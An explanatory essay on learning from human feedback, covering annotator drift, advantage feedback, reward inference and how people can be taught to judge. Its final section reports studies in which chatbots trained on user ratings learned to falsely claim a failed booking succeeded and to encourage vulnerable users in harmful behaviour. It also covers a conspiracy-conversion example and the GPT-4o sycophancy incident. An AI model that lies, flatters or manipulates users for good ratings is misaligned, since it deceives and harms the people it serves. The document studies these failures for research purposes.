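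For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. But when people chose an answer in 2024, they picked the stronger model's about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

People seem to have raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing which answers they preferred. The same voters became 1.90 points harsher each month, and the later newcomers joined, the harsher they were from their first vote. The trend remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty, though they couldn't read the prompts themselves.

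The models on the website improved almost steadily throughout this period, so it's hard to say whether better models caused the change. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make people harsher in the next, so any effect was probably gradual. We also can't tell from this study whether annotators' standards adjust to a particular model as it learns from them, because the models in these pairs weren't learning.

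Comparisons cancel out this kind of drift, because a stricter standard counts equally against both answers. But they wouldn't cancel out a change in what people expect the learner to do next, as with the two dogs at the gate, because such a change affects some actions more than others.

Absolute judgements don't have this protection. Chen and colleagues warn that people might reject in 2024 an answer they accepted in 2023, so a designer who pools labels from both years mixes two standards. They removed most of the drift by measuring it on other pairs of unchanged models. For 18 models that people judged often, this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

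Designers often collect new labels between rounds of training because the model starts to produce replies unlike those that people judged earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this, and separately recommends regular checks for drift in annotators' labels. It makes sense to combine the two, since each new round's labels come from a later date and may reflect a different standard. Having annotators judge some old replies again in every round would show whether their standard had changed.

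Cho and colleagues also tested PPL with new comparisons collected during training. On five robot tasks, PPL did about as well as PEBBLE, an established method, with 8.8% as many parameters. But the results depended heavily on which segments they chose for comparison, and the simulated judge couldn't become stricter over time.

People can also change their minds without any change in their standards. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties, people with fixed preferences whose choices matched them only 80% of the time would be equally consistent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). With choices this noisy, a designer would need many repeated comparisons to tell a gradual change in preferences from inconsistency.

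## What a human evaluation must contain to define an objective

A trainer's press of "good" does not show what the trainer compared the behaviour with, how much better it was, or what giving no feedback would have meant. The comparison matters most, because changing it can reverse the ranking of two actions.

Suppose a dog can bring its owner a slipper or a newspaper. On Monday it brings the slipper and gets +1. On Friday it brings the newspaper and gets −1. If the owner gives advantage feedback, then

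worth of an action = worth of what the dog usually did at the time + feedback

On Monday the dog usually brought nothing, which is worth 0. By Friday it may still have been bringing nothing, or it may have learned to bring the owner's glasses, which are worth 3:

| What the dog usually did on Friday | Worth of the slipper | Worth of the newspaper | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought nothing (0) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Slipper |
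| Brought the glasses (3) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Newspaper |

The newspaper is the better choice if the owner's standard rose by more than 2 between the two days. If nobody recorded the standard, the same two labels fit both an owner who doesn't want the newspaper and one who prefers it to the slipper. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because any ranking will fit if the standard can be different for each label.

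Labels can be ambiguous even when the trainer judges both actions at the same moment. The dog near the gate got 0 for turning left and −2 for turning right, but turning right became the better choice once the dog had learned the correct path. If the same labels had come from a trainer who compared each turn with the best possible policy, turning left would always have been the better choice.

### When labels are enough

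The ambiguity disappears if the trainer measures every label against one known policy, because a learner can safely add up such labels. The comparison policy doesn't have to be good, and even one that does nothing would work. But the designer needs to know which policy it was before letting the learner choose whichever action has the highest label. That works if the comparison policy was the best one. Otherwise the learner may have to plan ahead.

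The trainer also has to use a single scale to label every action that matters. Trainers who give feedback by pressing buttons often don't do this. Suppose an owner presses +1 for every step the dog saves and −1 for every flower it tramples. A dog that adds up these presses will trample a flower to save two steps, even if the owner would rather it walked a hundred extra steps to avoid the flower.

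The evaluation must also define what silence means, because a trainer may be silent when satisfied or when distracted. A separate key for "as expected" would distinguish the two, but the trainer would have to keep pressing it after the dog had learned the task.

### Ways to fix the comparison

A designer can store the learner's policy version with every label. This takes little effort while the learner is collecting its own data, because the program can record which policy it is running. Old datasets often lack this information. To fill this gap, Cho and colleagues assumed that each segment came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. Results were only slightly worse when one policy had produced all the data, but much worse when several had.

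To put Monday's label and Friday's on the same scale, the program needs both the version number and the fact that bringing the glasses is worth 3 more than bringing nothing. The trainer also reacted to the policy they thought the learner had, which may differ from the stored one. MacGlashan and colleagues left this difference to future work.

Another option is to use only recent labels, as COACH does by discarding each key press after one update. This wastes human effort. If a trainer presses a key ten times a minute and keeps the same standard for five minutes, the learner never has more than 50 usable labels. The learner also stops learning when the trainer leaves. Ji and Chen compromised by keeping old judgements but comparing only those made within a few seconds of each other.

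The designer can also keep the reference fixed. In *CueLearner* (2025), a trainer gives relative feedback on the actions of a fixed "base policy", and a neural network learns to predict that feedback. The program can then use the predictions to adjust an action several times without asking the trainer again. But the feedback covers only what the base policy tends to do, so the designer has to collect new feedback on the adjusted actions or keep them close to the original ones.

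A fixed reference also becomes less useful as the learner improves. An owner with only two keys would give +1 to the slipper, the newspaper and the glasses, because each is better than bringing nothing. Switching to a better reference would separate them, but the earlier labels would stay usable only if someone judged the old reference against the new one.

Absolute scores seem to avoid comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a learner that gets one score, from a fixed set of levels, after each attempt. Under mild assumptions, the learner's average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. Giving one score per attempt is less work for the trainer than judging every step, but the learner has to work out which steps led to the score.

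The guarantee depends on what the scores mean, and people may not have a stable scale in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) argue that people often make up their judgements on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a reply was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. An objective built from such scores can therefore depend heavily on whose scores the designer keeps, though this result doesn't show which ratings were right.

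### Inferring the trainer's goal

A learner can also treat feedback as evidence about a reward function that it never sees. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a general way to do this. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and link every option to some robot behaviour. People are then more likely to choose an option if the behaviour linked to it has a higher reward:

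probability of choosing option c = exp[β r(c)] / Σ exp[β r(option)]

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour linked to option c, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably people choose the better one.

For praise and scolding, Jeon and colleagues link praise to what the robot did and scolding to what the person expected it to do. This gives

probability of scolding = L(β × [reward of expected behaviour − reward of actual behaviour])

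where L is again the logistic function. The comparison is now part of the model.

To apply this to the newspaper, let β = 1 and suppose the program initially assigns equal probability to the newspaper being worth −1 or 2. If the owner expected nothing, the chance of a scolding is 73% if the newspaper is worth −1 and 12% if it is worth 2, so one scolding raises the probability that the newspaper is unwelcome from 50% to 86%. If the owner expected the glasses, the chances are 98% and 73%, and one scolding raises that probability only to 57%.

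In this model, the owner's expectations can change while the reward function stays the same. The learner can therefore plan ahead using the reward it has inferred, without mistaking a stricter standard for a new goal. It can also combine feedback with other evidence about the same reward. When Jeon and colleagues tested which kind of evidence a robot should ask for, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons became more useful later.

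The main drawback is that the designer needs a model of the trainer. A program built on the false assumption that the owner expected nothing will become confident about the newspaper for a bad reason. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may also get the set of options wrong, and that a learner with a poor model of people could learn a worse reward function than one written by hand. Even with a good model, the exact calculation is often too hard to do.

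Silence can also count as an option. If a person could switch a robot off but doesn't, Jeon and colleagues treat this as a preference for letting it continue. Their model of praise and scolding has only those two options, so a designer would have to add silence as a third and decide what behaviour it stands for.

### Should feedback be an objective at all?

Some researchers think feedback should be used only as guidance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as replacing the task reward, and COACH and Advise as guidance that acts directly on the policy or its updates. In the guidance view, praise is useful because it changes behaviour, and a learner that tries to accumulate praise is misusing it. This view fits trainers who gradually reduce their praise, and it doesn't require them to express a whole objective through button presses.

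*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements in training chatbots, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. When annotators disagree, a designer who uses their judgements as evidence can treat some as possibly mistaken, but one who gives them authority can't discard a judgement just because it seems wrong.

The case for a fixed reward is strongest when circumstances change. Suppose a dog can walk home in two steps by a short path or in four by a detour. The reward is −1 for each step, plus 5 for getting home. A trainer who compares every step with the best policy gives feedback of 0 for each step on the short path, −2 for the first step of the detour and 0 for the rest.

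Someone then puts a fence across the short path. Under the old labels, pushing against the fence earns 0 forever, while the detour earns −2, so the dog keeps pushing. Under the original rewards, each push would earn −1 and the detour would earn 5 − 4 = 1, so a dog that could plan would walk round. The old labels fail because they include the value of where each step used to lead. In the maze experiments by Knox and Stone, robots that had learned only which way to turn in each cell couldn't get round a blocked route either.

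A learner with a fixed reward function can practise without its trainer. That makes a reward function useful, but it doesn't show that the trainer's feedback is one. The learner can treat feedback as instruction while the trainer is present, and as evidence about a reward function to use later. It is harder to establish whether people can give judgements consistent enough to serve as that evidence.

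### Teaching people how to judge

Designers can try to change how people judge instead of fitting a model to their habits. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes attempts to make people compare segments by either partial return or regret. Regret is always measured against the best decisions, so people who used it consistently would not become stricter as the learner improved.

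Participants learned how a simulated delivery vehicle earned and lost points, then chose between pairs of short routes. In one experiment with 124 people, some saw each route's partial return and others saw its regret. Each group's choices moved towards the measure it saw. This shows that such influence is possible but not that it is practical, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward function.

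The researchers then trained people to use either partial return or regret, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training again changed people's choices. In a later, different task with a spaceship, people trained on partial return still used it more than untrained people did, but training on regret had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that people found calculating regret tiring, and the group trained on regret did report more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

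Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, though possibly by chance. In a version where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved choices towards regret, although the researchers had meant it to encourage a different measure.

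In most of the experiments, the changed judgements also led to better reward functions. An exception was training on partial return in the original task, which made the learned reward functions worse even though people followed the instructions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from such choices.

These results suggest that designers can influence the comparison people make, but can't rely on a well-phrased question alone. But the participants knew the correct reward function and judged fixed routes. A better test for policy-dependent feedback would train people to use regret, then have them judge a learner as it improves, to see whether their standard stays the same.

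The researchers suggest collecting judgements of both partial return and regret. A judgement of partial return records that winning a lottery is better than losing, while a judgement of regret records that buying the ticket was a poor decision.

### When the learner influences its evaluator

So far the trainer's standard has changed because the learner improved. A learner can also change what people want or believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would rate being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same action at +100. If the system shows them to him at each of three steps, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at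 each step will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if the person comes to evaluate things differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition also covers a dog trainer who becomes stricter because the dog has improved. But the trainer still ranks the outcomes in the same order, whereas Bob's ranking has reversed. A designer could check for a change in ranking by asking people to rank the same outcomes again later. If the ranking has changed, somebody has to decide which ranking to use.

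Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which preferences a system should optimize when a person's preferences can change. Using the initial preferences can lock the person into them, while using the final preferences can reward the system for changing them. Another rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person prefers it to doing nothing, and in one example the only policy it allows is doing nothing. All eight rules either encouraged undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical.

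People whose preferences haven't changed can also give misleading feedback when they don't know what happened. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

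In another task, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Adding safety training or filtering out problematic conversations helped in some cases, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward such behaviour, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often real people would do so.

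In these experiments, each round of training used ratings of the latest version of the chatbot. Fresh ratings therefore do not protect against deception, even when it is known which version they describe.

Treating feedback as an advantage doesn't prevent it either. Suppose a chatbot lies about a failed booking 10% of the time, and users give +1 for the lie and −1 for admitting the error. Ignoring the step size, COACH changes the preference for lying by an average of

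0.1 × 0.9 × [1 − (−1)] = 0.18

If users become stricter and give 0 for the lie and −2 for the truth, the average change is still 0.18, because COACH's average change depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Here the users' mistake is in that difference, since they rate the lie above the truth.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the shift. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same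 kind of ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to finding this problem.

Human ratings probably aren't the only cause of such flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three ways, testing three families of open models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But these models learned from preference datasets, so the results don't rule out a larger effect when a company repeatedly trains a chatbot on its own users' reactions.

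OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when people come to regret what they first liked. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but reduces trust later. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for the learner to influence people, as it does with Bob. A learner that counted only his immediate reaction would leave him alone, because that reaction is −100.

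Ignoring later feedback wouldn't stop the booking chatbot, which gets its thumbs-up as soon as it lies. Asking users for a rating after they have checked whether the booking exists would remove the reward for that lie. Waiting to ask Bob would make things worse, because by then he would approve of what the system had done. A designer could instead ask people who haven't used the system to judge what it did to him. That would give the evaluation a reference the system hasn't influenced, but it would mean overruling Bob.
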